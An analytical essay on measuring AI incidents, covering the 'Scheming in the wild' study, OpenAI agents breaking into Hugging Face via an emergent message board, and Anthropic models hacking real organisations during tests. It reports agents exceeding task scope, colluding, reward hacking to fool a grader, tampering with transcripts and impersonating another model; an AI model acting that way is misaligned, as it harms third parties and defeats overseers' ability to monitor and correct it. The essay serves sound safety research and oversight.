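Knowing who was responsible did not seem to make a response more likely. One organisation had both built and deployed the system in about 45 per cent of all incidents, but in 33 per cent of those with a tagged response. Incidents in which neither the developer nor the deployer was known made up 9.4 per cent of the database and 29 per cent of those with responses. Most of them involved deepfakes. When fake nude images of female students circulated at a New Jersey high school, nobody could identify the maker, but parents,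 police, the school and lawmakers all reacted.

Because only 48 incidents had responses, the 33 per cent is about 16 cases and the 29 per cent about 14. The second figure also depends on whether editors tagged reactions from people who had neither built nor deployed the system. The finding that companies rarely explain themselves is more reliable, although some companies may have given explanations that nobody submitted. A 2026 taxonomy of responses draws on a larger set of 9,705 news articles, but it too is limited to responses that journalists reported.

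### The "Scheming in the wild" study

News coverage is especially thin for incidents in which an AI agent disobeys or deceives its user during ordinary work. These incidents worry safety researchers, but they are technical and rarely injure anyone, so few journalists report them. Users, however, often post screenshots of them. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched the social network X for such screenshots posted between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026. They work at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, and the UK AI Security Institute funded the project.

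The paper defines scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, which requires both misalignment and concealment. Its count also includes "scheming-related" behaviour, which may involve only one of the two, such as an agent openly ignoring an order to stop.

The pipeline had four stages:

| Stage | What was left |
|---|---|
| Keyword search | 3,391,950 posts |
| First screening by a cheap language model | 183,420 posts |
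| Score of at least 5 out of 9 from a stronger model | 895 posts |
| Merging of duplicates | 698 incidents |

The search looked for posts that mentioned AI, included either a term related to scheming or an expression of shock or fear, and contained an image or a link to a shared conversation. The first model removed the obviously irrelevant posts and was instructed to keep anything doubtful. This left 183,420 posts that might contain a transcript, although the study's abstract calls them all "transcripts".

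Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then read each remaining post and its images and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. It was instructed to choose the lower score when unsure and to assume an ordinary error when in doubt. A score of 4 means that innocent explanations remain plausible. A score of 5 requires a transcript or screenshot that clearly shows apparent misalignment or concealment, and a scheming-related explanation must be more likely than an innocent one. A post can still score 5 if the evidence is partial, the behaviour is minor or the post's credibility is questionable. Of the 698 incidents, 516 (about three-quarters) scored 5, the minimum needed to qualify. Another 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7, one scored 8 and none scored 9.

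In the incident that scored 8, an agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used code library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, the volunteer who maintained the library, rejected the change. The agent then wrote and published a blog post that attacked Shambaugh by name and accused him of "gatekeeping". The agent's owner later released its instructions, which had not been written to provoke anything like this.

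Other cases were smaller but involved behavior that researchers had previously seen mainly in experiments. A Gemini agent restricted to planning reportedly started a second agent that had permission to edit files. In another case, a user asked an agent running on the Chinese model Kimi to start Claude Opus. The agent failed to do so and pretended to be Claude Opus for seven hours.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues found no catastrophic incidents, and the most damaging ones they found were not the clearest examples of scheming. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted a live system that held two and a half years of students' submitted work. An agent managing a cryptocurrency treasury sent tokens worth about $270,000 to a stranger who had asked for a small sum. The researchers acknowledge that poor understanding of instructions or consequences could explain such cases better than any hidden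 aim.

To check the scoring, two human experts graded 52 posts, and the researchers compared their consensus with the scores from nine models. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement, the two experts agreed with each other at 0.70, and Opus 4.6 agreed with their consensus at 0.77, which is good for a difficult judgement. But the researchers picked the 52 posts to include many relevant examples, whereas only about one post in 200 in the full set reached the threshold. If the model wrongly passed one irrelevant post in 400, it would produce about 460 false reports, roughly half of the 895. A test on 52 posts is far too small to detect such an error rate.

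The study also merged duplicates imperfectly. Software grouped posts with similar wording, then merged groups that named the same product and the same kind of action within 60 days. This correctly reduced 112 posts about one deleted email inbox to one incident. But the researchers then split five posts about Replit into five incidents, although their notes describe two of them as follow-up reports and a third as a round-up of several agents' mistakes. One of the remaining two, about a database deleted during a code freeze, appears to describe the July 2025 case in the Agent Incident Registry, three months before the study period began. These errors are too few to change the total much, but they show that the study dates incidents by when people posted about them.

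### Worse behaviour, more use or more posting

Shaffer Shane and colleagues found 65 incidents in the first month and 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold rise. Posts that passed the first screening rose 1.7-fold, from 31,159 to 53,449, and posts that combined AI with any negative reaction rose 1.3-fold. More talk about the subject therefore does not account for the whole increase. Their statistical tests also make chance a very unlikely explanation but cannot distinguish between the other possible causes.

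The count is the product of three quantities that Mengesha and colleagues distinguish, here how much people use agents, how often that use goes wrong, and how often people post good evidence when it does. If posting rose 1.7-fold, the product of the other two rose by 4.9 ÷ 1.7, or about 2.9-fold. The rate of misbehavior would then be unchanged if people used agents 2.9 times as much, and would have halved if they used them 5.8 times as much.

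A large increase in use is plausible. OpenClaw, an open-source framework for running agents, came out in November 2025, and the study's first month ended on 12 November. The agents in both the matplotlib case and the deleted inbox case ran on OpenClaw. Several companies also released models better suited to agent work during the five months of the study. People may also have given agents riskier jobs, which an expert quoted by Common Dreams blamed "hyperbolic marketing" for encouraging.

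The number of screenshots people posted could also have risen by more than 1.7-fold. The screening figure measures how much people discussed the subject, but an incident is counted only if there is a convincing screenshot. Users who saw the story of the deleted inbox spread may have been more likely to save and share evidence of their own. Shaffer Shane and colleagues mention this possibility, and their data do not rule it out.

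The remaining explanation is that models became more inclined to act against their users. This may have happened, but the study provides no separate evidence for it. Testing this would require running successive models on the same tasks or obtaining companies' figures for incidents per million agent runs. Most likely, users encountered this behaviour more often mainly because far more of them were running agents.

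Later figures have not risen steadily. The centre now runs a permanent Loss of Control Observatory. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high as researchers warn* (2026) reported that the observatory recorded more than 300 incidents in July, almost double June's total. Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026) gives 158 for June, 306 for July and 1,664 for the year so far.

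The earlier study found 319 incidents in the 32 days to 12 March, or about ten a day, the same rate as in July. If the yearly total runs to the end of July, the months before June averaged at least 240 incidents. June was unusually quiet, and much of the near doubling was therefore a return to the earlier level. This comparison is valid only if the observatory kept its method unchanged.

### Paying people to find cases

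Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, gathered cases through its Misalignment Bounty, which offered rewards for clear, reproducible examples of agents pursuing unintended or unsafe goals. The bounty received 295 submissions, and nine won awards.

Another researcher can run a winning example again, change one detail and see whether the behaviour persists, which isn't possible with screenshots or most posts on X. But people competing for a reward have a reason to search for conditions that make an agent behave badly, so the winning cases show what agents can do in some circumstances rather than what ordinary users should expect. Nine of the 295 entries satisfied the judges, but that proportion doesn't measure how often agents misbehave.

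### What the collections miss

Journalists prefer surprising and controversial stories, and most of what they publish never reaches a database. The reports in the AI Incident Database are almost all in English, and a few people connected to it have submitted hundreds each. Richards and colleagues noticed seven incidents involving police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire from sound recordings, and suspected that a small team of editors had taken an interest in the subject. X has many software developers and AI enthusiasts, so posts there probably overrepresent coding agents and underrepresent AI in hospitals, schools and government offices. Employees bound by confidentiality may not post at all.

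One prolific source can change a result. In the Agent Incident Registry, 336 records describe generative AI systems that took the action themselves, and 24 per cent of those records involve real harm. One security researcher's website was the first source for 75 of the 336. Excluding that site's records raises the share with harm to 31 per cent, and excluding those from the ten largest sources raises it to 40 per cent.

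None of the collections records how much people use AI, so none can give a rate. Globaia, citing the Stanford AI Index, reports that the AI Incident Database had fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022 and 362 in 2025. Use of AI grew so much over those years that the count would have risen even if each use had become safer. The OECD instead measures incidents as a share of all AI news. It says that coverage of incidents has grown but their share has fallen, though in a presentation on the same monitor it described the share as stable. Either result is a useful check on the rising counts, but the share would also fall if newspapers printed more stories about AI companies' profits, so it is a poor measure of danger.

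Comparisons between types of system have the same weakness. In the registry, 8 per cent of the records about simple assistants involve real harm, against 54 per cent of those about fully autonomous agents. Most of the records about assistants come from security researchers reporting weaknesses before anyone was hurt, while more than half of those about autonomous agents describe real attacks or failures, so the sevenfold difference does not measure how much danger autonomy adds. When Kumar and colleagues recalculated the shares for the full catalogue as if every group had the same mix of sources, they got 42 per cent for assistants and 45 per cent for fully autonomous agents.

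Technical detail is scarce even in the registry designed to collect it. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources do not show whether any safeguard worked, and no record shows what access the agent had to its tools. By contrast, Carl Macrae identified 24 sources of risk in the first crash in which an autonomous vehicle killed a pedestrian. Richards and colleagues point out that he could do this because transport investigators had published detailed findings, which exist for hardly any other AI incident.

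### What the counts can still show

The people who maintain these collections do not generally claim to measure how common incidents are. Kumar and colleagues use their registry to look for gaps in safety tests. They compared it with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 tests for agents, all of which involve an attacker hiding instructions in something the agent reads. The registry contains 92 failures with no attacker, 87 of which caused real harm. An agent could pass every InjecAgent test and still delete a database on its own initiative. A few dozen well-documented cases are enough to show that the tests leave something out, even without an estimate of how often such failures happen.

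Patterns in the type of harm can be similarly useful. In the MIT AI Incident Tracker, the share of incidents involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025, and systems for generating images, voices or video now account for about half of reported incidents. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts news coverage into 14 themes and identifies which are gaining or losing attention. Both are affected by changes in what journalists choose to cover, so a falling share is weak evidence that a type of harm is declining. The tracker also shows a declining share of incidents caused by weak or unreliable systems, but the number of such incidents could have grown while fraud grew faster. A sharp rise is at least a reason to look for better data, such as police or bank records for fraud.

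Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare their method to Britain's Yellow Card scheme, in which patients report suspected reactions to medicines. Regulators cannot verify every report, but they can use clusters of reports to decide which medicines to examine. Posts on X can also arrive within minutes, while the EU's AI Act gives companies between 2 and 15 days to report a serious incident. That speed would be valuable if an agent were causing damage in many places at once.

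Many incidents never become public, so the collections also give a lower bound, but only if the recorded cases are genuine and distinct. For "Scheming in the wild", a cautious reader might start from the 182 incidents that scored 6 or more, though even those rest on a model's reading of posts that few people have checked. The true number is almost certainly far higher. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites an Axios report from September 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour by the companies' models. Many of those may be trivial, but the companies have the full records needed to check.

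## One case investigated from outside: OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI had transcripts of what the agents did, including the reasoning they wrote out, whereas most entries in the incident databases rest on a news story or a screenshot. OpenAI let three outside researchers study about 1,300 of the transcripts. The researchers and OpenAI published separate reports on 26 August.

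### The signs in May, June and early July

The problems began during training, two months before the break-in. On 12 May an agent needed a file it could not reach, so it left a note on an internal service that many agents shared, asking for the file. Other agents found the note and started leaving their own. OpenAI's technical report describes the result as a message board, which the company had not planned. By 26 May some agents had also reached the internet in ways OpenAI did not allow. An internal team noticed both the message board and the internet access at around that time.

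In a more serious incident on 26 June, agents took administrator control of the shared service during ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability with 898 tasks. In each task, a model tries to break into a program through one specified flaw. A security tool raised an alert the next day, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the service as a message board and as a route into the rest of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

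Late on 4 July the agents' traffic overwhelmed the service and it went down. While restoring it, responders discovered that someone or something had gained administrator access. They took the service offline, rebuilt it and fixed the security holes they knew about. Cybersecurity tests restarted on 7 July. On 8 July agents reached the internet again by a different route and set up a new message board.

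The hospital staff whom Hewitt and Chreim interviewed tended to fix a problem and move on. Similarly, OpenAI's responders repaired the software, but the next tests used agents with the same inclinations. According to OpenAI, the leaders of its incident response did not know about the message board at that point and did not see what the agents' communication meant. Yet one team had seen the board in May, and other staff had seen it in June. This is close to what Vaughan called structural secrecy, because the information failed to reach those leaders without anyone having to hide it.

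### The break-in, and who found out when

On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face login credentials that users had left exposed online and shared them on the message board. The next day agents began extracting data from Hugging Face's servers and then ran their own commands on them. Within 13 hours of the first command they had administrator-level access to several of the company's systems. They downloaded four private code repositories and some private data before Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

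OpenAI knew nothing about this. Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that somebody had attacked it. In its forensic analysis, it counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. On 17 July OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attacker had affected OpenAI's data. Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

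OpenAI discovered its agents' involvement while looking into a different attack. On 19 July a security tool flagged agents breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure, some of them running on another unreleased model. Staff who followed up found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored on an outside site. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July. Hugging Face might have traced the attack to OpenAI anyway, since its investigators had already found the address of an OpenAI server.

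The online commentary *Anthropic isn’t talking in that much detail in public* points out that people outside OpenAI know about its internal failures only because the agents attacked another company. Whatever the law required, OpenAI did not disclose the events of May and June until it had to explain what happened in July. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's network, an outsider's count of incidents would probably have been zero.

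### How three outsiders investigated

On 29 July OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation with METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities. METR assigned two of its staff, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and hired Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to work with them. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes three visits to OpenAI's offices, totalling six days between 29 July and 16 August.

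The agreement covered seven questions. Six were about the agents: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, and whether they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether ExploitGym itself had contributed to the behaviour.

OpenAI supplied a copy of the message board with about 1.2 million entries. Most were fragments of files that agents had split up to share them, and the researchers' software sorted the entries into over 70,000 messages and files. The researchers also had the 1,300 transcripts and spoke to nine OpenAI researchers at some length.

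The transcripts were too long for three people to read in full. Many ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Even at one million tokens each, they would contain nearly a billion words in total. Wijk and colleagues therefore used GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI sells to the public, for most of the reading. They had it search every transcript for twelve kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving a person or trying to warn someone, and write up what it found. They then read selected passages themselves. OpenAI provided the computing credits, worth about $400,000.

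### Checking what was missing

Investigators who get their records from the organisation under investigation need a way to tell what it has left out. Wijk and colleagues used the message board to check whether the set of transcripts was complete. They drew 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. A complete set would include the author of every message.

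The researchers first tried this in early August, and the transcripts proved badly incomplete. They had about 285, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Fifteen of the 100 messages concerned Hugging Face, and the researchers could trace only three of those to their source. OpenAI traced six with a more detailed search. It then repeated the test on about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack, traced a quarter of them, and estimated that the researchers had been working from roughly 30 per cent of the attack activity.

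OpenAI had earlier turned down a request for broader data because collecting it would take longer. After this result, it invited the researchers back and gave them 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. OpenAI included every ExploitGym transcript from the period that mentioned the message board, a simple rule that the researchers could inspect.

With the larger set, the researchers found the exact action behind 93 of 100 new messages. They say they traced six more to an agent in the set without finding the action, but their itemised results add up to 101, so one of the figures is slightly wrong. They concluded that agents in their set produced well over 95 per cent of the activity on the board, but that the transcripts captured only a little over 90 per cent of it because many had gaps. With a sample of 100, finding 93 is compatible with a true share of about 86 to 97 per cent.

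The test also applies only to the message board. Agents exchanged some messages elsewhere, though the researchers think these were a small minority. An agent that joined the attack without using the board would not appear in the messages or the transcripts chosen by that rule.

Even so, the check changed what the investigation found. Greenblatt wrote afterwards that the researchers' understanding of events and of the agents' aims had "shifted greatly" on the last visit (Jackson and Ford, 2026, *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, published by the news site Transformer). On that visit, for example, they learned that agents had altered some of the transcripts. They would have missed this if they had stopped after the two days originally planned.

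### What the agents did, and why

From 7 July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. About 1,200 of them took part in the message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and to work with other agents. Nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

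The agents that first looked for a way to cheat had usually received tasks that nobody could solve as intended, because the specified flaw did not allow a break-in. The test's creators introduced this defect by accident and estimate that it affects 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs. OpenAI counted 198 tasks, or 22 per cent, for which no model had ever produced a correct answer. This figure may be lower because the creators' estimate is too high or because models sometimes got correct answers by a route the test did not intend.

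Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated grader worked so that they could fool it. News reports generally said that the agents wanted to steal the answers, but within hours of setting up the new message board, they had worked out how to generate the answer to any task. They had read the research paper on ExploitGym and believed that the grader would read their transcripts and fail them for getting the answer the wrong way. OpenAI was not running any such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers on the first night and received full marks.

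The evidence for this motive is good, but that summary simplifies it. GPT-5.6 Sol classified the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and found 97 interested in the grader and 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts. It judged the grader to be the main motive for about 60 agents and solutions or transcripts for about 30. The researchers did not have time to check these labels carefully. OpenAI's report, published the same day, instead describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. The difference matters for prevention because hiding the solutions better would not alone have removed the agents' main reason for attacking.

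The agents cooperated more than the researchers expected. One agent with a large computing budget took over an earlier agent's work and sent out roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents sampled at random, 9 had received work from it, directly or through others. Some agents, under pressure from others, agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the rest.

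They also knew they were doing something OpenAI did not want. One wrote, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it," and carried on. Unlike in the case of the Chinese ship, investigators had the written reasoning. It is strong evidence of misalignment because agents stated the limit on their task before they crossed it.

A few agents held back. One recognised the attack as malicious and refused to take part. Another found a way to email the owner of a private dataset and asked the board for permission. The agent that had found the Hugging Face credentials vetoed the email as social engineering, which means manipulating a person to gain access. But such scruples rarely limited what the agents did. In all the transcripts, Sol found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them alerted one.

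At least 20 per cent of the agents expressed an interest in tampering with the record of their actions. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of the total, they made the record differ from what had happened. The researchers found only small and obvious tests of tampering, and the agents reasoned about deceiving the automated grader but hardly ever about deceiving people. OpenAI's report says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs used by its graders and monitors. This is hard to reconcile with the researchers' finding unless the graders and monitors use a different record. Future investigators will need to know which account is right, because they will depend on those logs.

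### How far to trust the findings

Wijk and colleagues could not run the model behind 95 per cent of the agents because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators could read what the agents had written, but they could not change one condition and see whether the behaviour stopped. For example, they could report that agents given impossible tasks tended to start cheating, but could not show how much less cheating there would have been on a test without such tasks.

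The researchers' reliance on GPT-5.6 Sol is a more unusual problem, because copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. Sol produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes that the researchers did not notice for some time. In one case it left a large amount of data out of a draft chart. In another it reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

Sol's accounts also tended to favour the agents. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-sounding description. Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the researchers asked another copy of Sol to review the case, its response suggested that the first summary might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, since the other agents had approved it. The researchers saw no sign that Sol was lying to them, but say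 they might not have noticed if it had been.

These weaknesses affect some findings more than others. Simple pattern-matching software measured the volume of messages, and tracing messages to their authors gave a separate check on how many agents used the board, so both figures are probably close to the truth. The figure of 700 attackers depends more on Sol's judgement, because Sol decided what counted as joining in. The claims about motives and concealment depend on Sol's judgement most. If Sol was too charitable, the agents may have tried to deceive people more often than the investigation found.

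Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process shut them down but do not know what it was. The attack was already fading when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents, so something other than Hugging Face's defences may have limited the damage.

### Whether the investigation was independent

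OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the evidence it supplied dates from 7 July or later. These dates excluded the message boards in May and the attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. The terms also excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and whether its planned fixes were adequate. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the work. The researchers' private version had over 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the report. The researchers paraphrased some of the others.

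Jackson and Ford give OpenAI credit for inviting outsiders but object that a company with strong reasons to protect itself chose the investigators and decided what they could see. OpenAI will also decide what to do about the findings, and nothing obliges it to invite outsiders again after the next incident. Airlines have no such control over the National Transportation Safety Board.

In their defence, the researchers say they took no payment and stand by their conclusions. They state at the top of the report that OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions except where noted, and one such note concerns how OpenAI had trained and used the main model. They also say OpenAI's staff were forthcoming. The best evidence for this is that OpenAI supplied far more data after the researchers showed their first set was incomplete, even though it could have held them to the original two days.

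Money was probably a minor influence. The credits paid for the analysis, and METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million over six months. Access matters more, because METR cannot do this kind of work without the companies' cooperation. An investigator who hopes to be invited back has a reason to leave things out of a report, as does an analyst who fears a Senate hearing. Wijk and colleagues write that they were aware of the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but they do not say which ones.

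The critics and the researchers disagree less than it first seems. Cotra wrote after publication that the public should not have to rely on companies to bring in investigators voluntarily. The report is best read as honest work by people who controlled their analysis but not their evidence or their questions. Its positive findings deserve more trust than conclusions drawn from what it leaves out. OpenAI had no obvious interest in exaggerating how many of its agents joined an attack, but the lack of findings about May or about training is not evidence that there was nothing to find, because no outsider was allowed to investigate either.

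### OpenAI's own explanation

OpenAI's technical report covers several matters that the outside researchers could not examine. They did not see the report before publication, and checking it was not part of their task.

The report attributes the incident to an unusual combination of three conditions: impossible tasks, models that kept working for a very long time, and messages from other agents that drew them away from their assignments. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other. Agents also became more likely to join the board the longer OpenAI let them reason. Both findings are correlations, and they overlap because an agent with an impossible task will also tend to work for longer.

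OpenAI traces the behaviour further back, to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many approaches and training strengthens those that earn a reward. Sometimes a model earns the reward without doing the task as intended, which researchers call reward hacking. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original, but it found a way to access the original, copied it and earned the reward. In another, an agent could not set the time on a social media post with the tools it had, so it gave itself full control of the computer and changed the time that way.

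When OpenAI searched its old training records, it found that cheating had increased over the training runs that contributed to the incident. In one of those runs, agents also increasingly probed systems outside the task. Serious kinds of unauthorized communication, such as passing on data the agents should not have shared, increased sharply during that run, although unauthorized communication overall did not become more frequent. OpenAI thinks the unauthorized communication began because it had trained models to work together through an approved tool, and they continued to communicate when the tool was absent.

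This history makes it hard to accept OpenAI's description of the incident as an "outlier scenario". The combination of events in July may have been rare, but the message board in May grew out of an ordinary training task with a missing file, and OpenAI itself found that training strengthened the tendencies involved. If that finding is right, similar behaviour was likely to appear again wherever a persistent model faced a blocked task and a weak barrier. The case also led Anthropic to search its own records for similar events.

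On security, OpenAI concluded that no single barrier will hold against large groups of capable agents, so a company needs several that do not fail together. It is cutting off its research systems from the internet more strictly and isolating risky agents in two independent ways. Its automated monitoring of models' written reasoning had concentrated on the models its staff used for coding, and it is now extending that monitoring to training and testing. The most serious alerts now page staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Other changes include more training against unauthorised actions and clearer rules about who can stop a test.

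OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI refined its searches for this kind of behaviour after studying the incident, so catching the same incident is weak evidence that the monitoring would catch a new one. Detection also seems to have been only part of the problem, since people received alerts on 27 June and 5 July and allowed the tests to continue or restart. The 30-minute rule may therefore do more good than the extra monitoring, if staff still follow it when they are under pressure to finish a test.

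The report gives no reason for the advice on 27 June to let the run continue, and no account of what the team that saw the message board in May did with the information. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response, but leaves its handling of such incidents in training and testing to a separate review. Its report contains nothing about its own staff comparable to the Challenger investigation's account of what the engineers told the managers the night before the launch.

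Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, also noted that OpenAI did not publish the prompt it had given the agents, any code, or the real messages that its staff had shown at a security conference on 5 August. Hugging Face's post-mortem, published on 29 July, was slightly shorter but included code and evidence from its systems. Wijk and colleagues describe some of the prompt. They report that it told agents to use only the specified flaw and said that other approaches would fail, which makes it unlikely that the agents simply misunderstood the task.

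### Measured against METR's own proposal

METR published *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents* on 28 July, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI. A propensity is what a model tends to do, rather than what it can do. In a report that May, METR had documented 44 incidents at major AI companies in which agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions. METR wanted companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or at least reviewing it closely.

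According to The Decoder's summary of the proposal, investigators should first establish which models took part, under what conditions and safeguards, how the models' reasoning developed, and whether they deceived people or colluded. Investigators should also ask whether the models would have done something worse in other circumstances. The second part is a root-cause analysis that extends to training. Investigators would look for the training runs that had rewarded the behaviour, find out whether it had emerged suddenly, and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would address the causes.

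| METR's proposal | The investigation of August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Establish the models, reasoning, deception and collusion | Covered |
| Assess the safeguards in place | Excluded |
| Ask whether agents would have done worse | Excluded |
| Trace the behaviour to training and judge the fixes | Excluded, though OpenAI gave its own account |
| Run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour | Main model unavailable |
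| See complete transcripts or test environments | Transcripts covering a little over 90 per cent of message board activity in one week |
| Interview staff | Nine researchers |
| Search the training data for similar incidents | Not done |
| Retrain without parts of the data to see what changes | Not done |
| Take weeks or months | Six days on site |

METR had allowed for quicker, narrower investigations that would give the public the basic facts first, and this one fits that description. It described what happened fairly well, but the public has only OpenAI's account of the causes, and nobody outside the company has checked it.

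OpenAI blames impossible tasks, persistence and messages from other agents, but nobody knows how much each contributed. More reading cannot settle that, but a researcher with access to the model could test it by running the model only on solvable tasks, or on the same impossible tasks with no message board to find. If agents still tried to break out when working alone, controlling their communication better would not be enough to stop them.

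Retraining a version of the model without the tasks that rewarded cheating would test OpenAI's explanation of where the behaviour came from. This would cost much more than the simpler experiments, which need only the model itself, and OpenAI has kept that in restricted storage. Retraining would also require OpenAI to reveal training details that it removed from the researchers' report as trade secrets.

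## Companies searching their own records

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching its own test records for anything similar. It published the results a week later in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The search covered 141,006 evaluation runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. In six of them, a model had broken into the real systems of outside organisations without Anthropic noticing.

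Only an AI company can do a search like this, because no one else holds all the transcripts. The search does not depend on a journalist taking an interest or a user posting a screenshot. But the company also chooses which records to search, how to interpret what it finds and whether to tell anyone.

### Three incidents in six runs

All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine in a fictional scenario and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Irregular, an outside company, had built the test environments. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic. The models also ran without the filters that block hacking in Anthropic's products, as is normal in such tests.

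Four of the runs involved Claude Opus 4.7 and the same exercise, whose fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. The model attacked the real company and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs it eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but it did not stop. In two of them it argued that the real company must be part of the exercise.

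In the fifth run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public registry that programmers worldwide use. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's infrastructure. Early in the run, the model had written that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then convinced itself that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems' clocks gave the year as 2026.

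The sixth run involved an unreleased research model that could not reach its assigned target. It scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's application. Later it noticed that the system was unconnected to the exercise, concluded that it was real, and stopped.

Anthropic halted its cybersecurity tests on the day the search began, and notified the three organisations on 27 July. By the time it published, it had reached two of them, and neither had noticed the intrusions. The earliest intrusions dated from April.

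The search missed a set of runs with internet access, which staff found in August while assembling transcripts for METR to review. One contained a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a third party's machine and read one person's personal information. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including training records and many tests unrelated to hacking. Software flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

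Anthropic's openness led to bad publicity, which a company that had never searched its records would have avoided. The headlines included PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) and, in September, Muncaster's *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (2026).

### What six runs in 141,006 can show

Six runs in 141,006 is a rate of 4.3 per 100,000. If every run had the same independent chance of going wrong, the 95 per cent confidence interval would be 1.6 to 9.3 per 100,000, which is the range of true rates reasonably compatible with that count.

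However, the runs were not independent. Four of them repeated one exercise and went wrong because of the same coincidence of names. Counting each of the three incidents once gives a rate of 2.1 per 100,000, with an interval of 0.4 to 6.2. Even this interval is too narrow, because all three incidents happened in environments that one partner had built, all with the same kind of fault.

Neither rate predicts what Claude would do elsewhere. BTW Media, a technology news site, warned against using the total of 141,006 runs to calculate a failure rate, because the runs differed in model, test, configuration and date. The total also includes runs in which the model had no reason to look beyond its target. A more useful rate would be how often a model attacks an outsider when its task has stalled and a route to the internet is open. Calculating that requires the number of runs that met both conditions,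 which Anthropic has not given.

Changing the set of records changes the answer enormously:

| Events | Records | Rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 runs | 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first search | 4.3 |
| 3 incidents | The same 141,006 runs | 2.1 |
| 7 runs, including the fourth incident | About 481 million transcripts | 0.0015 |
| 9 runs | 43 runs of a UK government test | 20,930 |

The last row comes from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute had given Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. In 9 of the 43 runs (21 per cent), the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. That is about 4,900 times the rate in Anthropic's first search, which also included Mythos 5. The difference reflects the circumstances far more than the models.

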